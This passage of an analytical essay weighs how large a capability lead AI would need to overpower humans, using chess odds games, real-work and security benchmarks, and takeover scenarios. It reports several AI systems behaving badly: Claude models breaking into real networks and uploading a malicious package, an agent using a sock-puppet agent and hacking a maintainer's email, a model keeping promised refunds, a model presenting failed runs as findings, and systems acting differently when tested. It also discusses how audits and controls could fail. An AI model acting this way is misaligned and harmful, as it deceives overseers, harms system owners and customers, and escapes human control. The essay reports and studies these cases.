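| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Half a point from 9 games |
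| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 1 win, 13 losses, 2 draws |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2 wins, 7 losses, 5 draws |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20 points to 14 |

Nakamura, one of the best fast chess players alive, scored 12.5 per cent at knight odds. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games without a win, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more difference than it did. Nakamura had also drawn a match at queen odds, but in bullet chess, where each side has only about a minute for the whole game.

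In one contest, the chess engine Leela played without its queen against humans who gave up only a knight. The organisers offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in its first 300 games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The organisers then let players add a second per move, but only Xiong, who won the prize, managed even a level score. Most participants found draws easy to get, because Leela accepts a repetition of moves when it is still far behind, but beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

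All of these games were fast, and extra time most helps the side with more material. A player who is a rook ahead can win without brilliant moves if they have time to check that each move is safe. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and with money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, roughly that of a master, and Leela moved at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. In each game Leela lost, its opponent had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97 per cent. Even so, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse than in blitz at the same odds. The organisers estimate that a slow match would be fair against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds or about 2600 at knight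 odds.

A strong human can still beat the bots if the handicap is large enough. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated about 2480, practised against them with ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that he won one and drew 14 of 77 games at knight odds, scored 28 per cent at rook odds, and scored 94 per cent at queen odds.

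There is also a version of Leela for beginners, which starts without two or more pieces. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), Gillen sorted its games by the human's rating and the time allowed for each of 14 handicaps, ranging from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. He suspects that the data make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning move on to a harder setting while people who keep losing stay. People also tend to copy Leela's speed and play worse than they would against a person. One user supplied over a thousand games in a single rating band. When Gillen later estimated the rating needed for an even match at each handicap, he thought his figures were a couple of hundred points too high.

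A reader who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess tried Leela without its bishops and knights, and won after nine attempts, one of which ended in stalemate. They had given up trying to beat Leela without its queen. They thought superhuman search helped much more when there were many possible moves. Once Leela was down to a rook, they could check each of its few moves for danger. Exchanges leave fewer possible moves, which is why titotal sought them and Leela avoids them.

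So titotal was right that some handicap is enough for an amateur, but it must be larger than the experiment suggested. An extra queen was plenty against an engine that played as if titotal were another engine. Against one that plays to exploit human mistakes, titotal would probably need more than an extra queen. An estimate of the safe handicap based on the best engine in 2023 would have been wrong within two years, even though only the engines had changed.

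### Familiar openings

Another argument about the limits of skill draws on how AlphaZero plays. Silver and colleagues listed the 12 openings that appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, discovered all of them and played each frequently in training. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues from this that AlphaZero wins by doing what people do, only more effectively and consistently, rather than by finding a secret shortcut. It controls the centre, guards its king and restricts its opponent's options. The post is an excerpt from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which also cites an analysis of AlphaZero's network. During training, the values that best explained the network's judgement of each piece settled close to those in chess books.

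In the excerpt's industrial example, a superintelligent AI asked to make more paperclips would presumably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their suppliers, much as a consultant would. That seems a fair guess for a well-understood process, but it is less reassuring in a contest, because a chess player can recognise every move an engine makes and still lose every game.

A commenter objected that Go looks different from chess. People had studied Go for even longer, yet professionals changed their openings after AlphaGo, for example by invading corners very early, which teachers had long discouraged. Another reader suggested comparing games by how much room they leave for strategy. A perfect tic-tac-toe program never surprises us, AlphaZero occasionally does at chess, and the best Go programs do so more often. If the trend continues, a superhuman strategist in the real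 world would often do things nobody had considered. Three games are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that superhuman programs' use of familiar openings may be specific to chess.

The excerpt also predicts that a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush AlphaZero at queen odds. It values a pawn at 200 rating points, so playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from 3500 to about 1500. That rating looks far too low for an engine trained to give odds, but judging by Benjamin's 94 per cent, the predicted result seems right when the grandmaster has ten minutes to think.

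### Positions that no skill can save

Erik Hoel gives an extreme example of a resource advantage in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines playing chess against an AI a hundred times more intelligent than people at everything people do. The AI has only a king and eight pawns, while he has a full set of pieces. Hoel is not a practised player, but he expects to win easily, and he is surely right. The AI would fail because no plan can win from that position unless its opponent blunders badly. Hoel calls this a Kobayashi Maru, after a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win.

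His next example is StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the AI had to start 30 seconds late. His last example is a game he calls Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which the AI starts with a single drone on a map already covered with human bases.

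Hoel expects intelligence to matter less as games become more complex, because noise grows, predictions fail and greater numbers matter more. The odds games suggest the opposite, since Leela does best when it keeps the board complicated and worst when few pieces remain. Both can be true, because war is complicated like chess but also involves a lot of chance.

His StarCraft figure is also a guess. One of titotal's readers pointed out that strategy games often give the computer extra resources at higher difficulty settings, and good human players beat it anyway. In those games the humans are more skilful, and they overcome handicaps that would defeat a weaker player.

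Hoel's readers questioned the last game more than the first two. One noted that Genghis Khan and Alexander came close to winning it, though both began with princely resources. The same reader thought an AI might not need weather forecasts if it chose a plan that works in any weather, but would have little reason to attempt conquest if a safe niche served it better. Hoel's example also depends on the AI remaining alone, and a drone that could copy itself or recruit some of the people in those bases would be in a different position.

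### What would count as a queen

titotal doesn't claim to know what an extra queen would correspond to in a war with an AI. It would have to be much more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. titotal lists several features of real conflict that favour the cleverer side: secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal. On the other side of the account, an AI discovered early might face every army in the world. It is hard, titotal writes, to outthink a missile flying towards one's servers at 800 kilometres an hour.

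A resource lead can disappear twice as fast when the opponent can use what it captures. A captured chess piece leaves the board, but in shogi the player who took it can put it back on the board as their own. If titotal loses a knight at queen odds, the nine-point lead falls to six, but under the shogi rule it would fall to three. Computers that an AI broke into, money it stole and people it persuaded would all change sides in the same way.

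Many of humanity's resources might also resemble titotal's rook, which was valuable in principle but stuck in a corner while the game was decided. An air force can destroy a data centre, but it is of little use against copies of a program on machines that nobody has identified or that hospitals need.

In chess, both players can see who is missing a queen and know that the game has begun. A missile helps people only if they know that they have an enemy and where it is. Finding that out takes skill; as one of titotal's readers put it, "Detecting deceit is a battle of brains". The most serious weakness in the chess analogy is that an AI could stay hidden and use its skill to reduce its handicap before the fighting started.

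Other differences favour people. The grandmasters in the table had no computer help. If they had used Stockfish, they would have won almost every game, even at knight odds, because Leela's tricks depend on replies that an ordinary engine wouldn't play. titotal suggests that a weaker AI under human control, together with humanity's resources, might defeat a much more intelligent one. A resource advantage and a trustworthy adviser together help more than either alone, because the adviser only needs to prevent blunders.

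Leela also learned people's weaknesses from hundreds of thousands of practice games. An AI planning to seize power could not practice against humanity like this, though it might have learned a good deal about people from their writing. Gillen quotes a proposal to control powerful AI systems through similar handicaps. Developers would give the AI little time for hidden reasoning, little information about their safeguards and no second chance after a failed attempt. He sees odds chess as a tiny analogue of that situation, but his doubts don't depend on it. He worries that developers will keep making such an AI smarter and giving it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape.

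One of Hoel's readers had a similar worry about society as a whole. An AI may never need to take the world's resources by force, because people could find its decisions so much better than their own that they hand the resources over. Each handover would shrink people's resource advantage, whereas the handicap in a chess game is fixed before the first move.

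## How AI now performs in open-ended work and on real networks

People are more likely to hand decisions to AI once it does their ordinary work well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models could do its employees' jobs. In a round published in November 2026, it graded six recent models by hand, and none met the standard it expects of staff on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

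### Doing Epoch's jobs

Epoch ran the first round in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model got roughly the background a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

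The score is the share of Epoch's requirements that a model's output met. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch would be happy to leave the task to the model.

| Round | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading 65 per cent as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 82 per cent it would do so about once in seven attempts, and at 95 per cent about six times in ten.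 Real requirements aren't independent, but the example suggests that acceptable work could stay rare for a long time and then become common quite quickly.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a chart too crowded to read, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. In the November round, models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models performed as well as a contractor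 but not as well as an employee.

Epoch has also stopped using one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, so "none on any task" makes AI's performance sound slightly worse than it is. However, Epoch has dropped only this one task. In an earlier test, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job. AI failed at everything, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

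This work is far more open than chess, with no list of moves, no exact score and no second attempt. But someone at Epoch had already chosen the tasks and written them down, the models could do everything on a computer, and nobody was trying to stop the models. Epoch's exercise mostly leaves out choosing the task, which is part of most senior jobs.

Other judgements from the same weeks are similar. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, with important gaps that are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Owen (2026) answers "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from another Epoch test.

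### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

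*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the expert takes, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, so doubling the length of a task is like adding a fixed number of points to an opponent's rating.

The horizon is a weak measure of reliability. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, but it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99 per cent horizons.

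METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In January METR (2026) was already running short of tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The models that Epoch tested in the autumn are several releases newer, so their horizons are probably too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

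A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, and models usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything that takes a person 16 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts were new to each task, so somebody who already knew the project would have been quicker. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

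METR's most important warning is that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained and fully specified, and a program can mark them, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. It expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

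METR's tasks therefore share three properties with chess: complete instructions, a definite score and the chance to start afresh, with six runs at each task. Unlike chess, they have no fixed list of moves. The score is also less reliable than checkmate, because a model can sometimes earn points without doing the work. METR has people review suspicious runs.

### Work that a client would pay for

In the Remote Labor Index, people rather than a program judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, each of which a professional had already completed. A model's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as acceptable as the professional's.

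When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably, or six projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of the failures were below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, twice the next best score, according to a Reddit post relayed in ActiveWizards' newsletter *AI Engineering Signal #72* (2026). If that figure is right, the number of acceptable projects rose from about six to nearly forty in nine months, but a client would still have rejected five out of six projects.

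*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests AI only in fields where analysts at SemiAnalysis expect it to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance, biology and computer security. It reports that the best model scores 12 per cent. Anyone can write a test that current models fail, so a low score means little without a human score on the same questions. A low score on the index means more because a person has already completed every project in it.

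Freelance projects are a favourable case for AI in one respect, because the client has already separated the job from the work around it and described it well enough for a stranger to do. The client still has to decide what to commission and deal with the result.

### AI as a shopkeeper

Barak and Edelman expected a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI staff. Nobody has compared two such firms, but there have been some very small trials of AI management.

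In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, told people to pay into an account it had made up, and did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15.

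A second phase later that year used newer models and better software, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also made another copy of Claude the shopkeeper's chief executive, but this helped less than simply requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give stock away, and it lost more than 1,000 dollars overall.

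Models do better in simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with 2,218 dollars on average, compared with 844 for the one person who tried it, although it sold nothing in its worst run. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 8,000 dollars in a later version that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about 63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised refunds to customers and kept the money. A real shop that did this would lose customers and might face legal action, but the simulation didn't penalize it.

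The simulated business is close to a game, with complete rules, a score in dollars and unlimited restarts. The office shop also had a score in dollars, but it had no complete rules or restarts, and its customers could try anything. Its losses do not support Barak and Edelman's view that AI will be weak at long-term strategy, because pricing a drink and refusing a discount are short-term decisions, which they expected AI to make well. The shop failed mainly because Claude was too eager to please people who wanted its money, and Anthropic traced this partly to training Claude to be helpful. No trial has lasted long enough, or involved a large enough business, to test strategy over several years.

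### More code, and a few more programs

AI's effect can also be measured by what people produce with it. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

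A bottleneck would explain the difference between the first two figures. Suppose writing code takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

An increase of 180 per cent makes *k* equal to 2.8. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if *s* is about 0.36, so coding would have to be a little over a third of the job. Even if coding took no time, releases would increase by only 56 per cent until people sped up the rest of the job, which is deciding what to build, checking it, and agreeing that it is ready.

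This interpretation is rough, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work, and some of the extra code may have been worth very little. But the measures also become more open-ended from code to releases to downloads. Software can check a piece of code within seconds. Before a release, somebody has to decide that the whole program is good enough. A download depends on a stranger wanting the program, and writing more code doesn't give people more time to use software. The study measured people working with AI, so it doesn't show how much an AI could release on its own.

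### Breaking into networks

AI does much better at computer security than at running a shop. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

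AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the hardest of these. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier range, and its designers didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median run cost $168.

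Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a success rate much below 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That applies only to this network under these conditions, several of which helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from doing such work. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and the network had no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test doesn't show that a member of the public could direct the model to break into a real company's network.

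The missing security team probably matters most. In an earlier description of its ranges, AISI said they lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. Such a network stays the same while the attacker works, and a clumsy attempt only wastes time. Real defenders can notice an intruder and disconnect machines. Nobody has published a comparable test against a competent security team, so it isn't known how well the models would do against one.

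Zero Energy therefore had a definite goal, restarts without penalty and no active defence. Unlike a chess engine, the models had no list of possible moves and couldn't see the whole board, but they succeeded every time. Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task models can do with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate three months earlier was eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with just under threefold at the older rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the newer trend.

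### Real systems, by mistake

Some models have also broken into real networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models entered real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

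These cases show that the skills models display on test networks also work on at least some real ones, where there are no resets and the owners haven't consented. We can't tell from them how often the skills work, because companies disclose break-ins but there is no count of the times a model reached a real system and failed. An attacker that tries many systems will also find some badly protected ones, so a few successes are compatible with a low success rate against well-run networks.

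The cases are also evidence about control. The models had orders to attack, so they weren't pursuing a plan of their own, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra took part in unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits outside the AI system, such as blocking its internet access. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have such a limit, but an ordinary mistake removed it.

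### Easy to check, or heavily trained

AI can take over a hardened test network and prove famous conjectures, yet it has trouble designing a chart or refusing a discount. One explanation, consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm", is that AI succeeds where results are easy to verify. Another is that it succeeds where developers have trained it most, which so far means mathematics, code and security. If so, its weak areas should improve once developers turn to them.

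Both explanations fit most of the evidence above. It is easy to check whether an intruder controls a network, and security work is close to the programming that developers train AI models heavily to do. The two explanations lead to different predictions in three kinds of case.

| Case | If checkability decides | If training effort decides |
|---|---|---|
| A task with an exact score that developers have ignored | Capable models should do well | Models should do badly until somebody trains for it |
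| Open-ended work that developers care about | The gap should remain as models improve | The gap should close, one kind of work after another |
| Two models level on tests with automatic marking | They should be about equally weak at open-ended work | They may differ, depending on what each developer trained for |

Games are a good example of the first case. Slay the Spire is a strategy card game in which every run ends in a clear win or loss. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models could hardly beat it at all six months before October 2026, so an exact score had not been enough for them to play well. By October the best of them won more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic level, but the best won only 20 per cent at the hardest level, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. The models also did reasonably well at a sequel released this year, which can't have appeared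 much in their training data. But it isn't publicly known whether any developer trained models for such games, so the rapid improvement may have come from general improvements in the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable 5.2 is 17 points ahead on Epoch's real-work tasks. Anthropic evidently did something that helped with tasks no program can mark. Models also differ in ways that checkability can't explain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 in software, although both subjects are checkable. Fable's average on Epoch's real-work tasks rose from 65 to 82 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2, if the two rounds are comparable, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold. Neither should have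 risen so much if current methods couldn't improve performance on open-ended work.

How easily results can be checked still matters because it determines what a given amount of training costs. A program can check a million attempts at a proof for the price of the computing. If a person takes an hour to check each attempt and earns $50 an hour, a million attempts cost $50 million. AI companies could pay that for a valuable skill, but they couldn't get the results of a million ten-year business strategies however much they spent.

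Developers can save money by having an AI do the marking, but Epoch found that models rated their own output above better human work. A model trained on such marks would learn to produce more of what models already rate highly, and its scores would rise without its work improving. An AI marker would be more useful if developers kept correcting it against human judgements, but that would add time and expense.

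So training effort seems to be a better explanation than checkability for which skills have improved, though checkability seems to better explain how much effort each skill took. If so, AI should next become reliable at work that a competent person can judge in minutes, such as charts, short reports and small freelance jobs, and much later at work whose results take years to appear. AI should also keep improving quickly at security, because developers can set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks, restart whenever they like and score every round. AlphaZero learned chess under nearly the same conditions.

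Epoch could test this by repeating its tasks on new models and reporting research-design scores separately from those for graphics and data tools. If research-design scores stay low over several generations of models while the others approach 100 per cent, the case for a lasting divide will be much stronger.

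## How large a capability gap catastrophic scenarios need

If AI remains better at checkable work than at open-ended work, some AI catastrophes would be much less likely and others would hardly be affected, because they require very different leads over humans. A single system that outwitted all of humanity would need a lead like the one in chess, across many fields. Many systems, each about as capable as a skilled person, might need hardly any lead if people had already handed them enough control. A big lead in one dangerous field, such as hacking or weapons design, could also be enough.

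### One system against everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the single-system scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He also lists "cognitive superpowers" that could give an AI such a lead: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, improving AI systems, manipulating people, and planning strategy. Barak and Edelman discuss each of them.

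Barak and Edelman argue that hacking, research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, so an AI that excelled at them would not thereby lead a company or a country. That is true of human careers, but an AI that had broken into enough banks and power stations would have power without being appointed to lead. Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation, since it does little for an adult trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But the adult can still take the toy without persuading the child, for example by waiting until the child is asleep.

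The ability to improve AI matters most, because Bostrom thinks a system could use it to acquire the other five superpowers. If an AI had an independent 50 per cent chance of gaining each of the six, its chance of gaining them all would be about 1.6 per cent. If the ability to improve AI was still 50 per cent likely, but gaining it raised the chance of each of the others to 90 per cent, the chance of gaining all six would be about 30 per cent.

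Barak and Edelman reply that if progress comes mainly from more computing power, an AI can't improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire hardware, which is slower and easier to notice. But in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that further training of existing models could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems.

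Barak and Edelman offer a more theoretical objection to the idea that AI could surpass humans as humans surpass other animals. They compare the human mind to a universal computer. Once a machine passes a threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, resources matter more than the kind of machine. If people have passed a similar threshold, there may be no higher kind of mind for an AI to have.

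But a universal machine can still be too slow to compete. In its match with AlphaZero, Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second. A person who evaluated one position a minute, without sleeping, would need 114 years to match one second of that search. So an AI could outclass people even if they could in principle follow every step of its reasoning.

Nearly every objection based on the limits of games applies to the single-system scenario. Nobody can practise world domination a million times or score a plan for it in advance. AI may have little room to improve on human skill at forecasting and persuasion. People would start with most of the resources and have AI of their own, and a system with excellent average results could still have a fatal weakness, as KataGo did. AI research is at least partly an exception to the first objection, because developers can quickly run and score many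 small experiments. The weakest step in Bostrom's scenario is therefore the system's progress from brilliant AI researcher to brilliant strategist.

The AI Futures Project would answer that a better learner needs less practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The group sees no reason why future AI systems couldn't learn as efficiently as people, or more so. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will always learn slowly. But it doesn't show how much political experience even a very efficient learner would need, and that experience takes a long time to get.

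### Many systems in positions of trust

AI systems might also take control without any one of them being a genius. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His definition concerns who has power and sets no minimum for how clever each system must be.

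Christiano also describes tactics that would not require AI to surpass humans by as much as it does in chess, since human conspirators have used them for centuries. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from AI, tech companies or the government's own abuse of AI.

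Numbers and speed could make up for a model's lack of genius. Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40. Together they would do as many hours' worth of work as 8.4 million full-time employees. They might be no better than one good employee at making a single hard decision, and some work can't be divided up. But they could read every message in an organisation, or check all of a city's computer systems for ways to break in.

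Barak and Edelman themselves attribute human progress more to pooled knowledge than to individual brains. They think humans' advantage over chimpanzees in passing on what they learn probably matters more than their advantage in individual intelligence. This counts against scenarios with a lone AI genius, but it also suggests that a large population of moderately capable systems could be formidable, especially if they can share what they learn more completely than people do.

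Arguments that skill has a ceiling matter little in these scenarios, because the AI systems don't have to exceed it. Humanity's head start in resources is also less of an advantage. An amateur with an extra queen won nine games out of ten against Stockfish, but the queen would be no help if Stockfish might control it. People who let AI run their networks, factories and payrolls would be in roughly that position.

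The systems would still have to cooperate. In arguing against their Hypothesis 2, that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, Barak and Edelman say that a loss of control would require such systems to develop more or less the same goal. Systems with different goals would interfere with each other, and some might report the others. This is a serious obstacle if the systems come from many developers, but less so if they are copies of a single model, since their shared training could have given them all the same goal.

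Critics' practical proposals also look most promising when no system is far ahead of people. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing AI systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI remains close to human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group doubts that such controls would work against much stronger AI. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will.

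Controls can fail against weaker systems too. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. An audit could therefore make such a system look more trustworthy than it is.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes another of Christiano's examples, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The case is evidence that a system can treat people as obstacles well before it is much cleverer than they are. The agent's actions don't indicate a large gap in ability, because a dishonest programmer could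 have done all of them.

### One dangerous skill

An AI system can be dangerous even if it does only one thing well. Stockfish is harmless because chess is harmless, but a program equally far ahead of humans at breaking into power grids could do enormous damage while being useless at everything else. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on a hardened test network, which suggests that hacking could be the first dangerous field in which AI excels.

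A person could also supply whatever the AI lacked. Barak and Edelman distinguish losing control of AI from humans using it to make deadlier weapons, which they call a real risk but not the subject of their essay. They note that Stalin, Kim Jong-un and Putin have all controlled nuclear weapons. None of them needed superhuman judgement, because the weapons provided the destructive power. Someone with an AI that designed weapons could likewise provide the long-term aim, the money and the laboratory, so the AI wouldn't need to plan ten years ahead.

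If many people have access to such a system, the number of them may matter more than its exact lead. Suppose each group that has it runs an independent 0.1 per cent risk per year of causing a catastrophe. For *n* groups, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance is about 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with a thousand. Theft could increase the number of groups. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that security at the leading AI companies is too weak to rule out the theft of a very powerful system or the methods for building it.

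Two objections remain. The first is that some fields are limited by knowledge that only experiments can supply, so an AI might design a brilliant weapon on paper and still be wrong about how it behaves. This objection is stronger for biology than for hacking, where the experiment is just running the code. The second is that defenders would also have AI and could use it to write provably secure software. Barak and Edelman also mention deterrence, which has so far kept the United States and Russia from nuclear war. But deterrence requires an identifiable enemy with something to lose, and an anonymous hacker or a copied program may not be one.

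### Christiano's three-year warning

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Wells reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

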